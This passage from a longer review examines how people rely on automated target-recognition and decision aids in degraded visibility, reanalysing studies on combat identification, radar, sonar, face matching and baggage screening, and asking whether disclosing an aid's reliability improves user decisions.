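In this example, people could largely judge the aid for themselves in clear air, but depended on its stated reliability in fog. An experiment with only clear images would have shown almost no effect of disclosure. If the aid had always been worse in fog, the experiment could not have separated the effect of the aid's errors from the effect of the participants' poor view.

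Comparing the two effects of disclosure takes many participants if each person experiences only one of the eight combinations of disclosure, visibility and reliability. The standard error of this comparison in trust ratings would be four times that of a simple comparison between informed and uninformed people, so the same precision would take 16 times as many participants. It is more practical for everyone to experience both levels of visibility and reliability, in random order and with the aids presented as different systems. Disclosure should still differ between people, because participants cannot forget a reliability figure once they have seen it.

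The researcher should also measure how well participants do without the aid in both clear air and fog, and keep the base rate of targets and the mix of misses and false alarms the same in both. Otherwise, a 60% aid that mostly misses targets in clear air might be compared with one that mostly raises false alarms in fog. The researcher could show some participants "90%" beside an aid that is right 60% of the time, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the aid's behaviour, but would have to explain the deception afterwards.

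## What people do when their own view is poor

A live-fire experiment at a US Army range came close to the design just described. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, Kogler (2003) varied both how well soldiers could see and how reliable their recognition aid was, but every soldier knew the aid's reliability, so there was no uninformed group.

### Live fire through dark goggles

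Twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds at pop-up targets 75 to 200 metres away. Each run presented 10 threats and 5 friends, one at a time, and only the camouflage pattern distinguished them. A target stayed up for three to four seconds or until the soldier hit it. The soldiers had orders to shoot every threat on sight and to shoot at as few friends as possible.

The soldiers wore goggles that let through 75%, 10% or 2% of the light, and the darkest pair brought the light close to dusk level. The aid imitated a system that sends a coded laser signal to a soldier and waits for a radio reply from a transponder on the soldier's helmet. When a participant pressed a switch on the rifle, a headset played "friend" or "unknown". Each soldier completed three runs with each pair of goggles, one with no aid, one with a "60% reliable" aid and one with a "100% reliable" aid. The soldiers heard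 the aid's reliability before each run, a step Kogler added after comments from participants in a pilot test.

| Light through goggles | Friends shot at, no aid | Friends shot at, 60% aid | Friends shot at, 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Without the aid, soldiers in the darkest goggles shot at an average of 3.4 of the 5 friends per run, significantly more than in any other condition. With the perfect aid, they shot at none of 180 friends. When soldiers wore the two lighter pairs of goggles, the 60% aid roughly halved the number of friends they shot at, but those differences were not statistically significant.

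The soldiers failed to shoot at about one threat in nine overall, with no significant difference between conditions. Without the aid, they shot at 108 of 120 threats when wearing the lightest goggles and 103 of 120 when wearing the darkest. Combined with their shots at friends, these counts give a d' (a measure of how well they told threats from friends) of about 1.7 with the lightest goggles and 0.6 with the darkest. With the darkest goggles, the soldiers could barely tell the two patterns apart but still shot at most targets.

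Using the aid did not slow participants down. They took an average of 3.3 seconds to fire at a threat with it and 3.4 seconds without it, even though consulting it took 1.9 seconds.

After each run, the soldiers reported how much they had relied on their vision versus the aid, in steps from 100% vision to 100% aid. On average across the two aids, they attributed about 54% of the decision to vision with the lightest goggles, 38% with the middle pair and 18% with the darkest. This effect of visibility was highly significant (F = 14.2, where F compares differences between conditions with random variation).

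Stated reliability had a smaller effect. Soldiers attributed about 31% of their decision to vision when the aid was described as 100% reliable and 41% when it was described as 60% reliable, but the difference was not significant (F = 3.3, p = 0.098). With only 12 soldiers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 percentage points, so the survey does not show that soldiers ignored the stated reliability.

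The soldiers' answers may also not accurately reflect how much the aid influenced them. Wearing the lightest goggles, one soldier shot at all five friendly targets without an aid and at none with the perfect aid, but reported relying 80% on vision.

### What "60% reliable" meant

The 60% was the share of friends that the aid recognised. In each run, it labelled three of the five friends "friend" and the other two "unknown", and it labelled all 10 threats "unknown". If "unknown" counts as correct for a threat, the aid was right on 13 of 15 targets, or 87%.

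"Friend" was always correct, and "unknown" meant a threat 83% of the time (10 times in 12). The odds that a target was a threat were 2 to 1 before a soldier consulted the aid. "Unknown" raised them to 5 to 1, and "friend" reduced them to zero. A soldier who took "60% reliable" to mean that four messages in ten were wrong would have badly undervalued both messages.

### Did the soldiers misuse the aid?

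Kogler argues that soldiers wearing the darkest goggles relied mostly on the aid and tended to shoot when it labeled a friend "unknown". With the 60% aid, the number of friends shot at rose from 9 in the lightest goggles to 17 in the darkest. Kogler presents this as an example of misuse, or overreliance.

A soldier who relied on the aid completely, shooting at every "unknown" and sparing every "friend", would have shot at two friends per run. In the darkest goggles, that would have been better than the 3.4 that unaided soldiers shot at, but soldiers with the aid did better still, at 1.4. In the lightest goggles, complete reliance would have been slightly worse than unaided sight, with which soldiers shot at 1.7 friends per run. Soldiers with the 60% aid shot at only 0.75 in those goggles, so they must have used their eyes as well.

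No soldier shot at more than two friends in any run with the 60% aid, which suggests that the shots went to the two it had failed to recognise and labelled "unknown". If so, soldiers shot at 38% of these friends in the lightest goggles, 50% in the middle pair and 71% in the darkest. Without an aid, they shot at 33%, 37% and 68% of all friends. In the darkest goggles, then, soldiers were hardly more likely to shoot at a friend labelled "unknown" than at any friend when they had no aid.

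Whether a soldier who can see nothing should shoot at an "unknown" depends on how bad each error would be. If the odds are 5 to 1 that the target is a threat, shooting is the better choice unless hitting a friend is more than five times as bad as sparing a threat. An army might well think it is, in which case the soldiers required too little evidence before firing. They could have made this mistake without overestimating the aid.

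The experiment cannot show what effect announcing the reliability had, because soldiers who heard only the messages might have behaved the same way. The goggles did not affect the scripted aid, so the results apply to cases where only the person's view is poor. The combination rule gives the aid the most weight in those cases.

### When people make too little use of advice

Kogler's soldiers reported relying more on the aid as their view got worse. Entin, MacMillan and Serfaty (1994) found the opposite tendency in *Human fusion of image and numeric information in machine-aided target recognition*. People had to detect targets using both an image and numerical information of the kind an automated recognition system might supply. As the images became more distorted, they made too little use of the numbers.

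Entin and colleagues compared people's detection rates with those of a Bayesian model, which weighs the image and the system's numbers optimally and so relies more on the numbers when the image is poor. They also fitted a "quasi-Bayesian" model to people's rates to estimate how much they relied on each source. According to this model, people relied less on the numbers as the numbers became better relative to the images. The researchers suggest that operators may find it hard to judge the value of a system's numbers against what they see.

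This claim is stronger than saying that people did not increase their reliance enough. It also depends on the fitted model, because the researchers inferred reliance from detection rates rather than observing it.

### Distant figures in virtual reality

A newer Army experiment seems at first to support Kogler. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), 36 soldiers decided whether an animated soldier walking towards them was a friend or an enemy. The researchers analysed data from 29 of them and excluded the rest for reasons such as discomfort, very poor performance and drowsiness detected by eye tracking.

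The figure appeared 50 or 75 metres away. Its camouflage blended a friendly and an enemy pattern, and the correct pattern made up 51%, 65% or 100% of the mixture. Participants also watched nearby windows for a civilian. In one block of trials, a plain box surrounded the approaching figure. In the other two, a threat estimate appeared above the box, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer.

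The threat displays had little effect on errors overall. They seemed to change decisions only for figures that started far away and wore an unmixed pattern. The estimates for all figures with unmixed patterns were as follows:

| Starting distance | Display | "Enemy" answers that were wrong | "Friendly" answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | Box only | 10% | 34% |
| 50 m | Box and bar | 10% | 27% |
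| 50 m | Box and dots | 5% | 28% |
| 75 m | Box only | 18% | 38% |
| 75 m | Box and bar | 39% | 39% |
| 75 m | Box and dots | 33% | 37% |

With only a box, soldiers were wrong less often when they answered "enemy" than when they answered "friendly". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to caution learned in military training. When soldiers had a threat display, the difference disappeared at 75 metres. The researchers infer that soldiers trusted the display more when they could not see the figure well, and so abandoned their usual caution.

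The errors do not fit this explanation well. If the displays had only made soldiers more likely to answer "enemy", more of their "enemy" answers would have been wrong, but fewer of their "friendly" answers would have been wrong, because they would have mistaken fewer enemies for friends. But wrong "friendly" answers stayed about as common as before. The displays may instead have made soldiers less accurate at identifying these distant figures.

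That could happen without any change in trust. The display was least accurate while the figure was far away, and it may have distracted soldiers from the camouflage or prompted them to answer too soon. Response times might have helped test whether they answered too soon, but a programming error delayed the timing for distant figures by a varying amount, about a second, so the researchers excluded response times from the analysis.

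The size of the change is also uncertain. The plausible range for wrong "enemy" answers at 75 metres was 6% to 34% with only a box and 20% to 47% with dots, so the two ranges overlap. For the bar, the paper gives an estimate of 39% but a range of 1% to 22%, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

If soldiers turn to a display whenever their own evidence is weak, the display should also have affected their decisions about the 51% patterns, which were almost impossible to classify by eye. Soldiers got 48% of these wrong, close to guessing. The effect did not appear for these patterns, though the display may have been no more useful than the camouflage. Comparing each answer with the threat estimate on the screen at that moment would test reliance more directly.

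### Clutter in radar images

Radar images are hard to interpret even in good conditions, and trees and bushes add bright returns that resemble vehicles. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which 12 people looked for a missile launcher in 180 such images. Every image also contained two other vehicles. Participants saw each image both without help and with four boxes placed by a real detection algorithm. The boxes marked the launcher in two thirds of the images. Participants could turn the boxes off and choose an unmarked object.

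| Background | Correct without boxes | Correct with boxes | Confidence without boxes (1–6) | Confidence with boxes (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 94% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Beside a line of trees | 80% | 83% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Among scattered trees and bushes | 63% | 62% | 3.1 | 3.8 |

The boxes made people more confident in their answers in cluttered scenes, but not significantly more accurate. Confidence rose most in the most cluttered scenes, where people were no more accurate than without the boxes. An operator's growing confidence in a difficult scene is therefore poor evidence that an aid is helping.

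This average combines very different cases. In the most cluttered scenes, people found the launcher 82% of the time when the boxes marked all three vehicles and 51% of the time when they marked none. When the boxes marked no vehicles, correct answers took 14.5 seconds on average, compared with about 8.5 seconds when there were no boxes, and confidence averaged only 2.5. See and colleagues conclude that an aid whose marks are all false is worse than no aid.

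The comparison behind that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because it sets results from only the images with no vehicle marked against unaided results from all the images. The algorithm may have failed on images that people also found hard. On open ground, people found the launcher in every image with no vehicle marked, a higher rate than they achieved unaided across all the images, and false marks could hardly have caused that increase. The overall comparison in the table does not have this problem, because people saw the same images with and without boxes.

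Adams found a clearer benefit in a 1991 experiment reviewed by See and colleagues. Participants identified ships in infrared images at three levels of distortion, with an aid that was 60% or 90% accurate. Both aids improved accuracy and confidence at every level, and the 90% aid helped most with the most distorted images. This is consistent with Entin and colleagues, because people who give good advice too little weight can still gain most from it where they would otherwise make the most mistakes.

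### Expert analysts and a stated figure

The people in these radar and ship experiments were not necessarily experts, but Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested 12 expert radar analysts from the Israeli Air Force in *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, some of them targets, and the aid marked some objects with rectangles. In each block, the analysts knew whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were targets (the aid's positive predictive value). For comparison, they also searched mirror images of the same scenes without the aid.

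| Stated reliability | Targets found, with and without aid | Non-targets reported, with and without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% and 58% | 27% and 18% |
| 50% | 69% and 69% | 23% and 24% |
| 33% | 52% and 66% | 21% and 26% |

Analysts reported more objects of both kinds with the 80% aid than without it, and fewer with the 33% aid. Setter and colleagues conclude that the aid's reliability changed the analysts' response criterion but not their sensitivity. The paper's table gives the differences in d' with the wrong signs, but the average rates broadly support this conclusion. Calculated from those rates, d' was 1.16 with the 80% aid and 1.12 without it, 1.21 with the 50% aid and 1.22 without it, and 0.87 with the 33% aid and 1.06 without it, so a poor aid may have reduced sensitivity somewhat.

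These experts responded more clearly to reliability than Kogler's soldiers did in their survey answers, perhaps because they had a figure for what a mark meant and could apply it directly to a marked object. The published rates combine marked and unmarked objects, so it is unclear whether analysts discounted the 33% aid's marks or became more cautious about the whole image, which the figure did not justify. All the images were difficult, and the experiment did not test whether reliance changes as images get worse.

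### Difficult bags and covered faces

In baggage screening, overlapping objects often make X-ray images hard to search. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* had 18 students search such images for items such as knives and guns. Each student used an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and knew how often it was right. One version of the aid gave only "Danger" or "Safe". Another added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for images that were harder to search, so students could see where the aid was less certain.

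The graded messages did not help students with the 90% aid. Their average d' was 1.87 with these messages and about 2.8 with only "Danger" and "Safe". The aid's own d' was 2.56, which a student with the graded messages could have matched by treating "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". These students must therefore have overruled correct advice often enough to lose more than they gained.

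They may have done this mainly on the doubtful images, which by design were only about 16% of the images at this level. If so, signs of the aid's uncertainty led people to rely on their own judgment for the very images they also found hard. This is a guess, because the study did not report performance for each message. The study also had only six students at each reliability level, no unaided condition and no separate test of clutter or overlap.

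Face matching tests the effect of obstruction more directly. People decide whether two photographs show the same person, and a mask hides much of the evidence. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate how similar two faces were and how sure they were. An algorithm's decision influenced these ratings more when the faces were masked.

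That agrees with Kogler's survey, but greater influence is not always desirable. The mask may also have made a real algorithm's answer less reliable, as fog may when a person and an algorithm use the same video.

People can follow a label even when they don't intend to, and this need not involve trust. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an earlier experiment in which a fictitious algorithm gave the right answer in 60% of trials, the wrong one in 20% and no decision in the rest. Participants were more accurate with correct labels and less accurate with wrong ones, even when told to ignore the labels.

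Yet people also resist good advice about faces. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five experiments by Carragher and Hancock with a simulated algorithm. Participants matched faces better with the algorithm's help when it was more than 90.5% accurate, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. They tended to overturn its correct decisions and failed to correct its errors. The same person can therefore rely on an algorithm both too much and too little during the same task.

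### Why the results point in different directions

Some of the conflict may come from what researchers count as more reliance. Suppose an operator uses the clear-air aid from the earlier example of criterion shifts (hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 10%), with the same assumptions. Suppose also that the operator's criteria after an alarm and after a silence always differ by 1.1 standard deviations, however well they can see.

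| Operator's view (made-up example) | Best gap between criteria | Actual gap | Correct alarms accepted | False alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, d' = 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 94% | 33% |
| Poor, d' = 0.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 79% | 62% |

The best gap is ln(81) divided by the operator's d', because the odds of a vehicle are 81 times as high after an alarm as after a silence. The operator used the aid the same way in both views, but a researcher who counted accepted false alarms would conclude that reliance had nearly doubled in the poor view. One who compared the operator with the ideal would conclude that it had fallen from half of what it should be to an eighth.

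Kogler counted the friendly targets that soldiers shot at, a number that rises whenever soldiers become less able to catch the aid's errors. Entin and colleagues instead compared people with an ideal model. Both results could be right if soldiers in the dark followed more wrong messages while people with distorted images gave good advice too little weight. This does not explain why Kogler's soldiers reported relying more on the aid.

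The kind of aid they had may explain that better. It simulated a reply from a friendly soldier's transponder, a signal that dark goggles could not affect. People may discount an aid's advice when it analyses the same distorted image they are looking at, and some discounting is then sensible.

The form of the advice could also matter. The "friend" message was easy to act on and never wrong, while numerical evidence has to be weighed against an image. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) found that people matched faces equally accurately with an algorithm's similarity score or its yes-or-no decision. With only the decision, they became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. A simple message may therefore increase agreement without improving accuracy.

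Kogler's soldiers also had only a few seconds for each target, which could have made them rely more on the aid, as *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports for face matching. In an experiment by Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991), described by See and colleagues, people had two, four, six or eight seconds to identify ships with an aid, and the time limit did not affect their accuracy. Their reliance could still have changed, because people can make up for having less time to look by following a good aid more often.

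People also need to notice that their view is poor before they have a reason to give the aid more weight. Dark goggles make a poor view obvious. In the radar experiment, people noticed clutter too, since their unaided confidence fell from 5.1 on open ground to 3.1 among scattered trees. People are overconfident about difficult faces, which suggests that some kinds of difficulty are harder to notice.

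## Telling users the reliability beforehand

Users who aren't told how reliable an aid is have to judge this from its answers. That is especially hard in poor visibility, because they often can't see which answers were wrong.

### What users infer without a figure

In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2001) had 91 students look for camouflaged soldiers in slides of terrain with an automated aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability made no difference to how much students relied on it, and misuse was more common than disuse at every level.

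*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), a later series of experiments with similar slides, found that students initially expected the aid to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid unless they had been told why it might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

One reason to tell users an aid's reliability beforehand is that it can spare them the many cases they would need to estimate it themselves. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes one error in ten cases on average, but an aid that is right only 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of doing at least that well. To estimate a reliability of 90% to within five percentage points, a user would need about 140 cases with known answers.

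Even long experience may not teach users how reliable an aid is. In a 2024 experiment at Dalhousie University in Canada, 98 people used an aid to judge whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange. The aid's reliability changed in steps of 10 percentage points over 300 trials, and participants never learned whether an answer was right. For 53 of them, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, yet their trust in it fell.

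In a second experiment, another 49 people started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose as it improved. A bad start may therefore be hard to overcome. But in the first block, this group trusted the aid less than people who had started at 50% did, so participants evidently had trouble telling a useful aid from one that was no better than chance.

Members of the same laboratory then measured reliance directly in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024). They analysed data from 80 people who gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Trust stayed level whether the aid improved or got worse. When the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as the experiment went on if the aid was improving, and less often if it was getting worse.

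Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on an aid can change without a change in trust. Their dependence may also have changed without anyone noticing that the aid had changed. A better aid disagrees with people mainly when they are wrong, and they are likely to be wrong on images they were unsure about. They would then switch to the aid's answer more often, even if their opinion of it stayed the same.

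In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed 80 people the right answer after every trial, but participants' trust still did not follow later changes in the aid's reliability. Those who started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout than those who started with one that was 50% reliable. The statistical test appears to treat each person's repeated ratings as separate evidence, so this difference between the groups is less certain than it looks.

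### How memories of an aid become an estimate

Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, describe how early experience could have such a lasting effect. They built a computer model of a user that has no separate mechanism for trust. It stores each encounter with an aid as a memory of the situation, the choice made and the outcome. The activation of memory i is

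A_i = ln(Σ t_j^(−d)) + noise.

Here t_j is the time since the user had that experience on occasion j, and d, set to 0.5, controls forgetting. An occasion four minutes ago adds half as much to the sum as one a minute ago, and every repetition adds another term. The model lowers the scores of memories that differ from the present situation. It then predicts the outcome by averaging its memories, giving more weight to those with higher scores.

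The team based the model on an experiment in which people searched aerial images for a red circle. For help, they could choose an arrow from an automated assistant, which appeared at once and was right 70% of the time, or an arrow from a human commander, which took five seconds and was always right. Before choosing, they saw the age of the assistant's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The assistant was wrong if the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

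People who saw one of these clues estimated the assistant's reliability at about 75%, and people who saw both at 80% to 82%. The model's estimates were similar, at 77% to 81%. They were too high because the model had mostly chosen the assistant when the clues were good, and the assistant was right 77% to 82% of the time in those cases. An operator who uses an aid mainly in clear weather could overestimate its overall reliability in the same way.

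Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that users also often underestimate imperfect aids, perhaps because they expect automation to be perfect.

The model also predicts that early failures reduce reliance on the assistant more than later ones. In one simulation, extra failures spread over the whole session reduced the assistant's reliability from 70% to about 63%. Given only the age of the data, the model then chose the commander 40% of the time, up from 28%. When the same number of extra failures occurred in the first third, it chose the commander 49% of the time. Putting them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out, because by then the model had many successes in memory.

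Lebiere and colleagues did not test these predictions on people. The text of their paper also says the model's reliability estimates fell after early failures, while the table shows that they rose slightly, so the model's choices are better evidence than its estimates. Still, the model's older memories fade, so it should eventually adjust when the aid changes, whereas Holland and Neyedli's participants did not adjust in 300 trials.

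### Using a stated figure to decide

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system*, told only half of their 24 participants how reliable the aid was, whereas Kogler told every participant. The response bias of those who were told matched the aid's reliability more closely.

According to the theory of response criteria, users need to know how reliable an aid's warnings are to choose the best criterion for responding to them. If the warnings are right 80% of the time, the odds of a threat after a warning are 4 to 1. A person with a d' of 1 should then set a criterion of −ln(4), or about −1.4, assuming both kinds of error are equally serious. If the warnings are right only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the best criterion is about −0.4.

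Wang and colleagues also found that reliance correlated with trust but not with belief about the aid's reliability. This fits Lee and See's account, in which beliefs affect behaviour through attitudes. A user could accept that an aid is 80% reliable and still not feel willing to depend on it.

However, the lack of a correlation between belief and reliance is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With 24 people, a correlation below about 0.4 would not be statistically significant. Participants who were told the reliability may also have nearly all repeated that figure as their estimate, which would leave little variation to correlate with reliance.

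An aid can have a bias that its overall detection rate does not show. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target detection and identification performance using an automatic target detection system*, had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated people by day and by night. The aid marked people without identifying them, but in some conditions it was more likely to mark enemies than friends, and in others the reverse. It improved detection more at night than by day.

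Suppose such an aid marks 80% of enemies and 40% of friends, and there are equal numbers of each. A marked person is then twice as likely to be an enemy as a friend, and an unmarked person is three times as likely to be a friend as an enemy. A user who knew only that the aid marks 60% of people could not work this out.

The soldiers' criterion for identifying marked people shifted in the right direction, but not far enough. Reiner and colleagues suggest that disclosing a known bias may help operators identify people. To disclose such a bias, the stated reliability would have to include separate detection rates for friends and enemies.

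### The sonar mine experiment

Mine-hunting aids are usually set to raise many false alarms, because missing a mine is so dangerous. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether telling users about this setting helps. They asked 70 adults, mostly young and none of them sonar specialists, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers had added the mines digitally, with realistic noise and shadows.

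Each participant completed two blocks of 100 trials with the aid, one at a low false alarm setting and one at a high setting, in varying order. Half of the images contained a mine. The aid was right 83% of the time at both settings and had a d' of about 2. One group was told the false alarm rate before each block and the other was not. Neither group got feedback after training.

The counts show what the choice of setting changed:

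| | Low false alarm setting | High false alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms on mine-free images | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Alarms that were right | 39 of 45 (87%) | 45 of 57 (79%) |
| Silences that were right | 44 of 55 (80%) | 38 of 43 (88%) |

A user should therefore trust the aid's alarms a little less at the high setting and its silences a little more.

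Participants who were told the aid's reliability beforehand reported more trust in it than uninformed participants did, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.04). Trust did not differ between the two settings in either group. Uninformed participants became more inclined to report a mine when the aid raised more false alarms, while informed participants' criterion changed less. Disclosure did not significantly affect sensitivity or confidence in finding mines.

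Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier criterion as an improvement because mines were equally common at both settings. Someone who combined their own view perfectly with the aid's answers would keep almost the same overall criterion, but so would someone who ignored the aid. Calculating separate criteria for images with and without an alarm would have shown which of these the informed participants were closer to.

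Participants were right on 84% of images in their second block without the aid, and on 81% and 82% with it. If their errors were independent of the aid's, the best way of combining their answers with the aid's would have made them right about 90% of the time. They fell well short of this whether or not they were told the aid's reliability.

Knowing the setting could have closed very little of that gap. By the same calculation, a person who combined evidence perfectly but used the low setting's figures at the high setting would lose only about half a percentage point of accuracy. The participants' main difficulty was combining the aid's answers with their own view, and people don't learn how to do that from being told a false alarm rate.

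### Did higher trust mean better calibrated trust?

The wording of the sonar script makes the informed group's trust hard to interpret. Participants were told to expect a false alarm on 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those percentages applied only to mine-free trials. False alarms occurred on 6% or 12% of all trials.

Taken literally, the script described an aid with twice as many false alarms. With the same number of hits, only 39 of 51 alarms (76%) would have been right at the low setting and 45 of 69 (65%) at the high one. The informed group still trusted the aid more than people who had been told nothing, so their trust can't have come from correctly understanding a favourable number.

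The way the script presented the setting may have mattered more than the percentage. Participants were told that their commander had chosen the setting for the mission, which could make false alarms seem deliberate and under control. *The role of trust in automation reliance* also found that explaining an aid's errors raised trust in it, even when that trust was unwarranted. To separate the two influences, researchers could tell a third group about the commander's choice but not the percentage.

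The experiment also could not measure how closely trust followed reliability, because the aid was equally accurate at both settings. Equal trust in both was reasonable if participants were rating overall accuracy, but if they were thinking of alarms, they should have trusted the low setting slightly more. The questionnaire scores cannot be converted to percentages, so it is unclear whether the uninformed group trusted the aid too little or the informed group trusted it too much.

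Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies test positive predictive values, the share of alarms that are right. That share would be much lower in real mine-hunting than in the experiment. If 5% of images contained a mine, about 25% of alarms would be right at the low setting and 16% at the high one.

### A warning that users could not act on

*Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a Canadian experiment that tested a more specific warning. Twenty-four people each played an infantry soldier who had to shoot enemies and spare friends. A hand-held map showed each friendly soldier as a blue dot. Such maps depend on a communications network, and bad weather or terrain can delay their updates.

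All participants began with a map that updated instantly. In the second block the map lagged by 10 seconds without warning, and in the third it lagged again, but participants had been warned. The last block returned to instant updates. Participants shot at over 90% of enemies in every block, but at significantly more friends in both delayed blocks. Warning participants about the lag made no detectable difference (p = 0.82).

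A person walking at normal speed covers about 14 metres in 10 seconds, so a friend could come into view with no blue dot nearby, just as an enemy would. A user who knows about the delay still can't tell from it where that friend's dot should be. The user would have to remember where the figure was 10 seconds earlier, if it was visible then, and check that place on the map.

Participants remained inclined to shoot when the map showed no dot, although they could have held fire more often. Bryant and Smith describe the effect of the delay as a shift in bias because the drop in d' was not statistically significant. But if people hit as many enemies as before and shot more friends, they must have been telling the two apart less well. When hit rates are near 100%, d' varies so much from person to person that a small experiment could easily miss a real drop.

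Participants always completed the unwarned block before the warned one, so some may have already worked out the delay and learned nothing new from the warning. A fairer test would use separate groups. The results still give reason to doubt that a warning can make up for out-of-date information when users have no practical way to correct it.

### Limitations and raw data

Two experiments from 2026 gave users something other than a reliability percentage. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 adults in the UK judged an AI system's assessments of skin lesions. One group received a warning that slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph could greatly change the result. Other groups saw examples of confident results, unconfident results or both, and one group saw no examples.

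People who received the warning gave different trust ratings for individual cases than the group that saw no examples, but their overall trust in the system did not differ after adjusting for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made little difference, and calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how far participants' case ratings were from the system's actual performance, while the introduction explained only another 3%.

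Much of that difference could arise even if nobody learned from the cases. If everyone gave a rating of 70%, they would be perfectly calibrated for a set with 70% accuracy and off by 20 percentage points for a set with 50%. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings, and the introduction explained another 5%. The study also didn't compare ratings of clear and blurred cases, so we can't tell from it whether people who had read the warning would apply it when a photograph was blurred.

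Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, studied an aid that predicted snowfall. Students had to decide whether to close a school, which was the right choice if at least six inches fell. The forecasts supported the right decision 70% or 90% of the time, but students were not told these rates. In half of the trials they also saw raw data, such as temperature, humidity and the direction of the storm.

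In the first experiment, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. The data raised students' trust in individual forecasts but made their decisions less accurate. More than half of the students thought the service with raw data was more accurate than the one without it, though both were equally reliable.

In the second experiment, the raw data matched the actual snowfall, so students could in principle use them to catch errors. They trusted these forecasts more but followed them less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. Short suggests that students did not interpret the data as intended. They may also have trusted the service more because it let them disagree with it.

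Students saw the actual snowfall after each decision, and those with the 70% service later estimated its error rate at about 32%, close to the true 30%. Those with the 90% service thought it had been wrong 16% to 18% of the time instead of 10%. A stated figure could have corrected that. It would have been less useful to the first group, who already knew the error rate and still followed about 85% of forecasts. That may have been sensible, because a forecast from a service that is right 70% of the time is worth following every time unless there is a good reason to think a particular one is wrong.

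### When disclosure makes a difference

Attitudes seem the easiest to change, since a few sentences raised participants' trust in the aid in the sonar experiment. But the change need not match the aid's reliability, because a reassuring account of its errors may have the same effect as an accurate reliability figure.

Telling users a system's reliability beforehand is more likely to affect their behaviour when the figure applies directly to the decision they are making. Wang and colleagues' participants and the Israeli radar analysts had predictive values, which apply directly, while the sonar participants had only a false alarm rate.

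Telling users the reliability improves accuracy only if it changes their behaviour in a way that prevents more errors than it causes. That is unlikely if the stated figure leaves the best decision unchanged. For example, if misses and false alarms are equally serious, an operator who can see almost nothing should accept an alarm whether it is right 79% or 87% of the time. A figure of 30% would be worth knowing, because the operator should then reject the alarm.

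Telling users the aid's reliability may also help more in fog, where they can check fewer of its answers themselves. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments compared informed and uninformed users in both clear and degraded sensing.

### Taking a clear-air figure into fog

Suppose half of the images contain a vehicle, and in clear air an aid has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%. A briefing correctly states that the aid's alarms and silences are both right 90% of the time in clear air. In fog, the hit rate falls to 60% and the false alarm rate rises to 20%, so alarms are right 75% of the time and silences only 67%. An operator who still relies on the briefing expects to find vehicles in 10 of every 100 unmarked images, but about 33 contain one.

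An operator warned only that the aid is "less reliable in fog" would not know how much less reliable it is, or that its reliability has fallen more when it gives no alarm than when it gives one.

Experience may not correct the mistake quickly. In Lebiere and colleagues' model, memories from an earlier condition outnumber new ones at first and continue to shape decisions until they fade. An operator who has used the aid successfully for months in clear air, and for only one morning in fog, would be in a similar position. Fog also hides the aid's errors, so the operator's new memories may make the aid seem more reliable than it is.

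Users may also not notice how much the conditions have changed their own performance. In the tank-search experiment by Monfort and colleagues, distance strongly affected how well people searched but had less effect on their trust in the aid. The researchers suggest that soldiers may not be aware of such changes in their performance. An operator who underestimates the fog's effects has little reason to question a reliability figure measured in clear air.

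A briefing could give separate figures for clear air, light fog and thick fog. Operators would then have to judge how thick the fog was and remember the right figures while they worked, unless a display did this for them.

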